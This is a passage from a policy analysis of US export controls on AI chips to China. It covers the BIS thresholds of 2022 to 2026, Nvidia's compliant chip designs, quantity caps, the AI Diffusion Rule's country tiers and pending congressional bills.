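The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first based its chip controls on arithmetic speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth together. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip's speed times its bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and excluding ordinary memory. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

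The thresholds closely match the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, which scores 4,992 and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS also wrote the rule to cover any chip "programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so that a manufacturer couldn't comply by slowing a chip down with software that the buyer could later remove.

But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by giving up whichever one was cheaper to lose. Nvidia gave up bandwidth. It sold China the A800, a version of the A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside as basically identical to those in the restricted products. The H800 also had weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use in simulations but AI developers hardly use at all. The H800's TPP was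 still 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could partly work around them. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and made up for some of the lost bandwidth by reorganising how the chips divided the work. Lost computing speed is harder to make up for this way, because a training run needs a certain number of operations however well engineers schedule them.

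### The October 2023 rule

A year later BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the rule that could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the bandwidth condition. Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around that condition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. From then on, the rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its links, including the A800 and the H800.

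BIS also defined the calculation more clearly. Companies had complained that the 2022 formula was ambiguous. It used the bit length of an operation's longest input or output, and chips often multiply short numbers but keep the running total in a longer format. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

The other change was a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have avoided the 4,800 threshold by selling more, smaller chips. If an A100 were cut into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but a buyer of all three would have the computing power of the original. Each piece would have the same density as the whole chip, because TPP and area would both fall by two-thirds. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0, and BIS set the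 density threshold just below that, at 5.92. However, the test doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density, so it would miss a quarter of an A100, which would have a TPP of 1,248.

Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the density by packing cheap, old-fashioned silicon next to the processor. The rule sorts data-centre chips as follows:

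| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| All other combinations | | Neither |

In the notification band, the exporter tells BIS about the planned sale and waits 25 days while BIS and other agencies review it. If they refuse, the exporter has to apply for a licence. BIS explained that these weaker chips could still train large AI systems in the hands of "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". That argument is about the total compute a buyer can assemble, so it fits a little awkwardly in a rule that measures chips one at a time.

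Del Sozzo and colleagues found that neither the 2022 thresholds nor the stricter later ones cover any Nvidia chip released before 2019, while most of its chips from 2020 onwards fall under at least one set. They then compared the best chip available in the United States, the B300, with the best that Nvidia could sell to a restricted country. The gap in TPP would be 3.54-fold under the 2022 thresholds and 23.6-fold under the 2023 thresholds, which the AI Diffusion Rule repeated in January 2025.

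When the United States agreed in December 2025 to let the H200 into China, the gap fell back to 3.54-fold, its level when the H800 was allowed, because the two chips have the same TPP. By this measure, the decision undid the 2023 tightening, although American companies had moved on to better chips by then.

The 3.54 figure also depends on counting the B300 at 4 bits, where it is unusually fast. At 8 bits, it is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Since 4-bit arithmetic is still more common in running models than in training them, the smaller figure is probably the better measure of a lead in training.

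### The H20 and the licence requirement of 2025

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would enter the notification band, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which a chip with its TPP would enter. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

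Nvidia designed the H20 to keep the memory and chip-to-chip speeds that the rule didn't measure. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100, and reads it faster. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the speed of the H800's. In 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory above a set bandwidth per square millimetre, but that restriction doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor.

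The result was a chip that was mediocre for training and very good for running models. That gap was perhaps tolerable in 2023, when developers worried mostly about training. It became more serious with the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, because they produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and the chip has to read the weights again for every token.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", and that the government's stated concern was use in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, also report that the concern was the chip's fast connections. Fortune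 (2025) reports that the controls also applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

The government had thus returned to bandwidth eighteen months after dropping it, this time to control more chips. The 2022 controls did not cover chips with slow links, however fast their arithmetic, whereas the 2025 licence requirement covered chips with fast memory or fast links even if their arithmetic was slow. The government imposed this requirement through a notice to a company about a named product and published no formula, so other manufacturers had to compare their chips with the H20 and guess what counted as a match.

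In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia made $4.6 billion from H20 sales before the requirement, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025). That summer the government reversed its policy again and began to license H20 sales to China.

### Matching the measure to the goal

A per-chip measure of arithmetic speed works fairly well for preserving a lead. A rival can still build a large cluster from weak chips, but it costs more because the rival has to buy, connect, power and repair more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 delivers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

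If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, the lead formula puts a rival with the leader's budget about five months behind when it can buy only H20s, and about three months behind when it can buy H200s. Counting the B300 at its 8-bit speed cuts those lags to under four months and about six weeks. All four estimates include the cost of the chips but not of the extra buildings and electricity.

The measure needs regular revision. Across all the chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth grew by about 23% a year and took 3.4 years to double. Over five years at those rates, speed would rise elevenfold and memory bandwidth less than threefold. To keep a threshold a fixed distance below the best chips, regulators have to raise it nearly every year if it is set in TPP, but can leave it alone for longer if it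 is set in memory bandwidth.

As arithmetic speed pulls further ahead of memory, chips spend more of their time waiting for data, so TPP also becomes a less reliable measure of what a chip can do. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the controls for leaving out memory size and bandwidth. Judging by the H20, they are right, at least for a government that cares about how widely a rival can use its models as well as how it trains them.

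Denying a fixed capability depends on limiting total compute, and any per-chip threshold has a basic weakness here because a buyer can reach the same total with more, weaker chips. A model that takes 820 H200s to train needs about 13 million TPP, which 5,500 H20s or 6,500 V100s can also supply. Neither of those chips exceeded the 2023 thresholds, and the V100 is old enough to buy second-hand. Slow links between chips would raise the number needed, particularly for the V100, but a patient buyer could accept a longer training run.

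TPP can at least be added up across chips, so it can serve as the unit for a limit on the total a buyer owns or a data centre holds. Density and bandwidth can't be used this way, since two chips with a density of 3 don't have a combined density of 6.

Lowering the per-chip threshold would help denial, but it would also cover more consumer devices. US rules already include a lower category, 3A991.p, which BIS created in October 2022 and which required licences for Iran, Syria and North Korea. In the 2023 text, it starts at 8 trillion operations a second, not multiplied by bit length. An H200 is about 250 times as fast as that at 8 bits, and many recent phones have AI processors that exceed the threshold. A threshold that low is workable when applied to a few countries with which the United States hardly trades, but applying it worldwide, as the denial goal would require, would mean licensing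 much of consumer electronics.

### Gaming cards and the limits of denial

The two goals conflict most directly over consumer graphics cards. Three RTX 4090s together match the TPP of an H200. People buy the 4090 in shops to play games, and a single card can run a capable open-weight model.

BIS set different rules for chips depending on their intended use. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt from the 2023 thresholds if its TPP is below 4,800. At or above that level, an exporter can sell it to China after notifying BIS. So a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 8 needs a licence, while a gaming card with the same TPP and density needs neither a licence nor a notification. Nvidia also used this threshold, replacing the RTX 4090 in China with the 4090D, a slightly slower card with a TPP just over 4,700.

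Exempting consumer cards makes sense for the goal of preserving a lead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that an international agreement on chips could probably leave them out. They concede that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips and may even be better value. But large companies already avoid building clusters from gaming cards, for legal and practical reasons, and a state that tried to buy enough to matter would attract attention. They also think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model that is very powerful for its time across large numbers of home computers.

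Scher and Thiergart worry more about scattered compute. They warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that anyone breaking a ban would have a reason to spread the work out this way. The two papers are compatible, because 5,000 data-centre chips under one roof are much easier to coordinate than chips spread across 5,000 living rooms. A designer who wants to deny capabilities to a small group should be concerned about the case somewhere in between, a warehouse with a few thousand gaming cards.

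Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could get modest amounts of compute from gaming cards, enough to run or adapt a model. They expect this to do little harm because they assume secure hardware protects the weights of powerful models, which would leave these actors with nothing very dangerous to run. That assumption doesn't hold while developers publish the weights of models only months behind the frontier.

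Even so, this doesn't mean a government should license gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie also argue that huge numbers are already in private hands and can't be recalled, so a control on new sales would inconvenience millions of players but barely slow a small group that can buy second-hand. This seems right, and it means no choice of chip metric will stop someone who only needs to run a published model. As a less burdensome option, they suggest a small tax on consumer chips that have fast networking or can run any software. This would push most new cards towards designs that are hard to misuse, like those of games consoles.

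### Chips designed to fit the rule

The history of the A800, H800, H20 and 4090D suggests an objection to setting limits on any measure of a chip. On this view, manufacturers will always build a chip that scores just below the limit and is as good as possible in every other respect, so regulators will always be one product behind.

Aarne and Petrie reply that technical definitions are never perfect but can be good enough. They think the October 2023 update appears to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. The smuggling supports their point, because buyers have little reason to pay a smuggler's price and risk losing the goods if a legal chip will do the same job.

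The H20 is the obvious counterexample to Aarne and Petrie's claim. It was a legal chip built to fit the 2023 definitions, and its sales reached billions of dollars before the government restricted it in the same month that they published their report. Their claim holds up better for training than for running models. The H800 had all of the H100's arithmetic performance relevant to AI, whereas the H20 had 85% less. To match a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a Chinese developer needed 10,000 H800s with somewhat slower links under the 2022 rule, but about 67,000 H20s under the 2023 rule.

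A measure is better judged by how much the buyer loses when companies design around it than by whether they can. By that standard the 2023 rule was a large improvement on its predecessor, even though Nvidia designed around it within weeks, but it left memory bandwidth unrestricted. A published limit on memory bandwidth in 2023 would have forced Nvidia to weaken the H20 for running models as well, and would have kept it from building up stock that it could no longer sell. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold H20s and purchase commitments in the quarter when the licence requirement was introduced.

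## Setting the performance threshold and the quantity allowed

After choosing what to measure, regulators have to decide how powerful a chip may be before its export needs a licence, whether that threshold should move, and how many chips a buyer may have. Disputes are usually about where the threshold starts, but how it moves can matter more within a few years.

### Fixed, falling and indexed thresholds

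A fixed threshold, such as the TPP of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023, stays the same until regulators change it. A falling threshold goes down as developers learn to do more with the same chips. An indexed threshold follows the best chip on sale, for instance at half its speed or one or two generations behind it.

The table compares a fixed and an indexed threshold in a simplified market. A chipmaker releases a new best chip every year, 1.6 times as fast as the last, which is close to the long-run growth rate for Nvidia's chips. It keeps its five newest models on sale. In the first year, the best chip is as fast as two H200s and both thresholds are set at one H200. The fixed threshold remains at that level, while the indexed one rises each year to half the speed of the best chip. A rival buys 100,000 chips a year, each as fast as the threshold allows.

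| Year | Best chip (in H200s) | Models above the fixed threshold | Rival's total under it (H200-equivalents) | Models above the indexed threshold | Rival's total under it (H200-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 of 5 | 100,000 | 2 of 5 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3 of 5 | 200,000 | 2 of 5 | 260,000 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4 of 5 | 300,000 | 2 of 5 | 516,000 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 5 of 5 | 400,000 | 2 of 5 | 926,000 |

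By the fourth year, the fixed threshold covers every chip on sale, so the chipmaker would have to design a slower one for the rival, as Nvidia did with the H20. The indexed threshold always covers only the two newest models, but the rival ends up with more than twice as much compute as under the fixed threshold.

If the leader buys 100,000 of the best chips each year, it always has twice the rival's compute under the indexed threshold, whereas its advantage grows to 4.6 to one by the fourth year under the fixed one. The indexed threshold therefore suits a government that wants to keep a steady lead and go on selling older chips, while the fixed one suits a government that wants the largest lead it can get and accepts losing sales of another chip model each year.

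Neither threshold denies the rival the capability here. By the second year, the rival has enough chips to train the hypothetical dangerous model that takes 200,000 H200s, even if software doesn't improve. A falling threshold does better. If each year software efficiency triples and the threshold falls by two-thirds to match, the rival's purchases shrink so fast that its total never reaches 150,000.

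But the chips it already owns become more capable as software improves. By the fourth year, its 148,000 H200-equivalents could do what 4 million could have done in the first. By then, the threshold would have fallen to a TPP of about 590, less than a third of that of Nvidia's V100 from 2017. A falling threshold restricts only new purchases, so it can't make up for generous limits at the start.

### Limits on quantity

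A threshold for single chips doesn't limit how many a buyer can own, so the rival in the example could match the leader under the indexed threshold by buying 200,000 chips a year instead of 100,000. A quantity cap can prevent this by limiting how many chips, or how much total TPP, a buyer or country may receive.

An absolute cap, such as 10,000 H200-equivalents per buyer, helps deny a rival fixed capabilities if officials lower it as software improves. A relative cap, such as a tenth of what the leader buys, helps preserve the lead because the rival can't catch up through imports, however fast the market grows. The relative cap is harder to administer because officials also have to know what the leader's own companies have bought. Neither cap limits the chips that the rival makes itself.

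### Choosing an index

An indexed threshold needs a definition of the best chip, and TPP is an unreliable basis for one. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip one generation newer than the H100 and H200, runs at about 4,500 teraflops with 8-bit numbers, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The later B300 is no faster at 8 bits, but its 4-bit speed raises its TPP to 56,000.

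When the B300 came out, a threshold set at half the best chip's TPP would have risen from 18,000 to 28,000. The H200 would have qualified at either level, but AMD's faster MI325X would have qualified only at the higher one.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, proposes an index based on time. Its *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* recommends that American chipmakers wait a fixed period, such as 6 or 12 months, before taking Chinese orders for a new chip. This rule needs no technical measure. Companies could plan for it, and they would have no reason to spend money on special chips for China.

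Its weakness is that a 12-month delay in chips delays models by much less, because the rival still gets each year's software improvements on time. Suppose effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. If the rival always buys as many chips as the leader, but chips that are a year older, and chips get 1.62 times as fast each year, it trails by only about six weeks. If it copies the leader's purchases exactly one year late, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, it trails by about five months. ITIF's six-month wait would halve both figures.

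### The January 2026 rule

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 15 January 2026, officials review applications to export certain chips to users in China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial as before. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

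The bandwidth limit covers memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not measure. BIS counts all the memory a chip reads, inside or outside the package, so a manufacturer can't get under the limit by moving memory out of the package. The limit is generous, however, at about 1.6 times the H20's bandwidth. BIS does not limit memory capacity or the links between chips, but exporters have to report both.

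The quantity cap applies to each product separately. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States since it first went on sale there. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. Companies therefore gain nothing by designing China-only versions of chips fast enough to need a licence.

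Exporters have to certify that filling Chinese orders won't delay any American order for their advanced chips or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer has to describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

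Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory can test a sample, but it must do the testing in the United States. Case-by-case review also applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China.

This detour lets the government charge for the sale. On 14 January, President Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that the tariff and the testing requirement together amount to a 25% export fee. It suggests that the arrangement may be a way around the constitutional limits on taxing exports.

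The fee does little to preserve the lead. If Nvidia passed all of it on to buyers, a Chinese company with a fixed budget would get 20% fewer chips, which would add about three weeks to its lag at fiftyfold annual growth.

Most of the design fits the goal of preserving a lead. The threshold allows chips one generation behind the best, the cap depends on what Americans have bought, and American customers are supplied first. Apart from the bans on military and weapons uses, no condition depends on what a model trained on the chips could do.

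BIS wrote the threshold as fixed numbers and included no procedure for raising them, so it isn't truly indexed. IFP expected new Nvidia and AMD products to put the H200 and MI325X two generations behind by the end of 2026.

The rule sacrifices much of the goal of denying fixed capabilities. CNAS judges that the rule allows enough chips to train models that match or exceed the American frontier models of January 2026. If the developers published the weights, groups that no exporter would supply with chips could use those models too.

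One condition might limit this. A company that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer model weights trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on its H200s without BIS's agreement. But the condition wouldn't apply to a developer that uses only its own chips, and to enforce it BIS would have to find out which chips a company had used.

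### How many chips the rule allows

BIS didn't publish a number for its cap, so CNAS estimated one from Epoch AI's sales data. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. Because the H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS assumed that 2 million of them were H200s. It estimated that 85% of those were in the United States, based on the US share of AI computing power outside China in early 2025. That makes 1.7 million H200s in the United States, so the cap, at half that number, would be 850,000.

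AMD had sold MI325X chips equal to about 97,000 H200s. Applying the same two steps to that figure adds about 41,000, for a total of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. IFP made its own estimate two months later.

| | CNAS | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold worldwide | 2 million | about 2.1 million |
| Share used in the United States | 85% | 75% |
| H200s allowed to China | 850,000 | 787,500 |
| AMD chips allowed to China | equal to about 41,000 H200s | 29,600 |
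| Total | about 890,000 H200-equivalents | 817,000 to 1 million chips |

The IFP and CNAS estimates differ mainly in how they calculate the American share. IFP used the US share of AI compute worldwide, whereas CNAS excluded China from the total. CNAS's method seems better for a chip that nobody could legally sell to China before this rule. IFP's upper figure of a million allows for sales that Epoch AI's data may have missed.

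CNAS also assumed that the government would license only the two chips on which it collects the fee. This assumption matters far more than the American share. CNAS estimates that China could import 2.3 million H200-equivalents if officials licensed every chip that meets the limits, including other AMD products and the H100.

CNAS compares its lower estimate with its forecast that Chinese factories would produce 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, which it calls very uncertain. It also describes the total as nearly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. IFP estimates that OpenAI had about 2 million H200-equivalents. If that is right, the cap would allow less than half as much.

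American customers had largely moved on to newer chips by early 2025, so the number of H200s in the United States is barely growing. The cap, which BIS wrote as a percentage of that number, therefore works almost like a fixed quantity. CNAS points out that a fixed quantity matters less to the lead over time. If American compute keeps growing about threefold a year, a shipment equal to 12% of it today would equal 4% after one year and 1.3% after two.

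As software improves, the same shipment of chips becomes a bigger concern for controls meant to deny a fixed capability. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, 900,000 H200s will be able to do in two years what 90 million can do today. If it improves threefold a year, they will be able to do what about 8 million can do today.

All of these estimates are upper limits. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H200, and Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, as Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

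### What American customers might lose

The supply certifications depend on whether a Chinese order takes chips from Americans, but the BIS rule contains no method for judging this. IFP proposes a method that treats chips already in stock differently from chips still to be made.

For existing stock, IFP finds only weak evidence of a loss. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its quarterly sales of Hopper chips fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025. Some American buyers might still want an H200 at the roughly $27,000 reportedly offered to Chinese customers, because US online prices were $30,000 or more. Resolving this would require Nvidia's private sales records.

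IFP finds strong evidence that new production of the H200 competes with newer chips for factory time, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, all of which were in short supply in 2026. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China early in the year. The best evidence of competition is that in March, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly switched that capacity to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, for American customers.

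IFP uses the memory each chip needs to estimate how much computing power Americans lose when H200s are made for China. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM3e, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 contains eight. Making 100,000 H200s therefore uses 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, those 75,000 chips have about as much computing power as 170,000 H200s. On this estimate, Americans lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

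The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers can't produce any more HBM3e and that every stack would otherwise go into a B200. That was a reasonable approximation for 2026, when all three big suppliers had sold out. It will become less accurate as they open new factories, but SK Hynix and Micron don't expect theirs to start mass production until at least 2027.

The loss also has less effect on the lead than you'd expect from the 1.7 figure. Suppose American developers own 10 million H200-equivalents and Chinese developers own 1 million. If Nvidia makes 100,000 H200s for China instead of 75,000 B200s for Americans, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 10 to about 8.9. If it sells China 100,000 H200s from old stock, the ratio still falls to 9.1. Most of the drop comes from the chips China gains, which the supply certifications don't limit.

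Strict enforcement would still reduce the total. If BIS accepted IFP's findings, Nvidia could sell China its unsold stock but nothing newly made, so the practical limit would be about 700,000 H200s instead of 850,000. BIS would also have to question the chip foundries, because an exporter can't know what a foundry would do with capacity the exporter didn't use.

### The dispute over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) defends the sales with Kessler's argument about the American technology ecosystem and with the conditions that protect American supply and screen buyers.

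ITIF had already made a fuller case for selling chips a little below the frontier. It argued that companies need large markets to recover the high cost of designing chips, and that revenue from China pays for research that keeps American firms ahead. It also argued that each sale takes business from Chinese chipmakers, which need customers to grow.

However, ITIF wouldn't have chosen this design. It objects to the government taking a share of the revenue, and it prefers a published waiting period to policies that change with each administration, or several times within one. It would also ban all sales to companies on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

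The revenue argument is fairly strong for chips that would otherwise go unsold, since 700,000 H200s at $27,000 each would bring in about $19 billion. It is weak for new production in 2026, because Nvidia expected demand for its newer chips to exceed supply, and when factories are full, a sale to China replaces a sale to another customer.

CNAS opposes the rule mainly because it thinks the safeguards are almost entirely unenforceable. Once chips are in China, one company can pass them to another. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used the company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Remote use is even harder to detect. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen and report their customers, although Chinese law requires them to assist the country's military and security agencies.

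This criticism is convincing for the goal of denying capabilities but less so for the goal of preserving the lead. A single dishonest cloud company can defeat an effort to keep the Chinese military from using advanced chips. But the 50% cap applies to China as a whole, and moving chips from one Chinese company to another doesn't increase the country's total. The lead depends on how many chips leave the United States, which customs officers can count.

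CNAS's other objection, which applies directly to the lead, is that BIS can change the rule at any time and can approve exports above the threshold. CNAS therefore regards the limits as a statement of current policy. It expects chipmakers to use the H200 decision as a precedent for selling Blackwell chips. A cap on old chips becomes less important as American compute grows, but the government loses that benefit if it raises the threshold with each generation.

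### Later rules and the bills in Congress

BIS's next major revision, the November 2026 rule, added a threshold for total compute but did not raise the existing threshold for China. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes none to the January limits. Under the new threshold, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another D:5 country. To stop operators from splitting the work, BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that are linked to work as one.

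Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. The denial goal requires a threshold this low, counted in total compute, but BIS applies it only to customers from particular countries. An extremist group based elsewhere could rent the same number of chips without triggering it. Under the January policy, Chinese companies could receive up to 850,000 H200s at home, yet a data centre abroad needs a licence for the chips if it will use more than about 760 of them to serve those companies.

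Members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from BIS. Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would set thresholds in law for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

| Chip | Treatment under the Senate bill |
|---|---|
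| TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200 | Ban |
| First marketed after 1 January 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Ban |
| Older chip with a TPP from 4,800 to below 21,000, such as the H200 | Licence possible, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Slower chip with fast memory or links, such as the H20 | Licence possible, after 30 days' notice to Congress |

The bill also uses performance density, so the ban covers some smaller chips. It would turn the January threshold into a temporary exception for old products. As Nvidia and AMD stop making those, the effective threshold for banning new chips would return to the TPP of 4,800 that BIS chose in 2023. The bill also defines the fast-memory chips that the government restricted by letter in 2025 as those with at least 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of bandwidth between chips, or 1,700 of both combined. A new chip like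 the H20 would need a licence but would not be banned, because its TPP and density are low enough.

BIS could not change these numbers until two years after the government had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee. If chip speeds keep growing by 62% a year, the best chip would become 2.6 times as fast over those two years. The delay is a serious defect in a regime meant to keep the threshold a set distance behind the frontier, but it suits senators who want that distance to grow.

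The bill also comes close to defining the lead as a ratio of compute. Before approving a licence, BIS would have to certify that the licence won't harm the American advantage over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. Almost any sale to China narrows that ratio a little, so a strict reading would prevent nearly all such sales.

The version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has the same thresholds and would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. Since the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president supports.

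WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks got his bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures that committee members wanted in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed before joining the package, which Congress still has to pass.

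Faisal reports that the negotiated version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas the bill Banks introduced set no end date. Even the shorter ban would keep Blackwell chips out of China until about mid-2028, more than three years after American customers began switching to them. ITIF's waiting period would have lasted one year at most.

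## Deciding which countries get access

The thresholds and caps in the January 2026 rule apply to China and Macau. Policymakers also have to decide how to treat other countries, because a chip sold in one country can end up in another. They can control sales only to the rival, control sales to every country, or sort countries into tiers with different rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the fullest attempt so far to use tiers both to deny fixed capabilities and to preserve a frontier lead, although companies never had to comply with most of it.

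### Controlling the rival, everyone, or tiers

The October 2022 rule took the simplest approach and concentrated on China, but Chinese companies could buy chips elsewhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the Diffusion Rule, cites public reports of Chinese companies using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. BIS had responded in October 2023 by extending its licence requirements to more countries, including several in the Persian Gulf and Central Asia, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

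Like smuggling, a gap in coverage harms denial more than it harms a lead. Suppose a rival can get 10,000 chips a year through each of ten countries. Closing nine of those routes cuts its supply from 100,000 chips to 10,000, which greatly helps a government trying to preserve a lead. But a small group that needs 820 chips can buy them all through the tenth country, so closing the other nine does almost nothing for denial. Denial therefore requires controls on nearly every country, including those that have no dealings with the rival.

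The goal of preserving a lead gives a government reasons to supply its allies freely. American developers can rent chips in allied countries, where the rival will find it harder to get at them than in most other places. BIS argued that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. One reason is electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicts that the United States will struggle to bring enough power online for its AI industry, and points to the large supplies available in Australia, Canada and Norway.

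### How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then exempted the trade that BIS considered safe. The top group contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other western European countries. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion (passing chips on to forbidden users) and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they wouldn't rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

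BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The rest of the world formed a middle group, where a buyer's options depended on how many chips it wanted and how much scrutiny it would accept.

A buyer with modest needs could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was

26,900,000 / 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H200s

Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H200s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and refuse applications after that. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get double the allocation.

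A company that wanted still more could apply to become a "validated end user", which required passing a review by several US agencies and meeting strict security conditions. There were two kinds. A national validated end user could build data centres in a particular country up to a limit that rose each quarter, and its chips didn't count towards the country's allocation. A universal one had to come from a top-group country and keep most of its computing power in trusted places, but could build almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

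A universal validated end user could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company with this status also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H200s could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia, more than that country's own allocation.

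| Part of the rule | Limit | Equivalent in H200s | How the limit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | Fixed |
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 49,900 | Fixed, but doubled with government assurances |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 to 320,000 | Rose on a schedule meant to follow the frontier |
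| Universal validated end user | 25%, 7% and 50% shares | Depended on the company | Grew with the company's own stock |
| Closed model weights | 10²⁶ training operations | – | Rose if a better open-weight model came out |

BIS also left the single-chip threshold at a TPP of 4,800, so the rule would have covered a growing share of the chips on sale.

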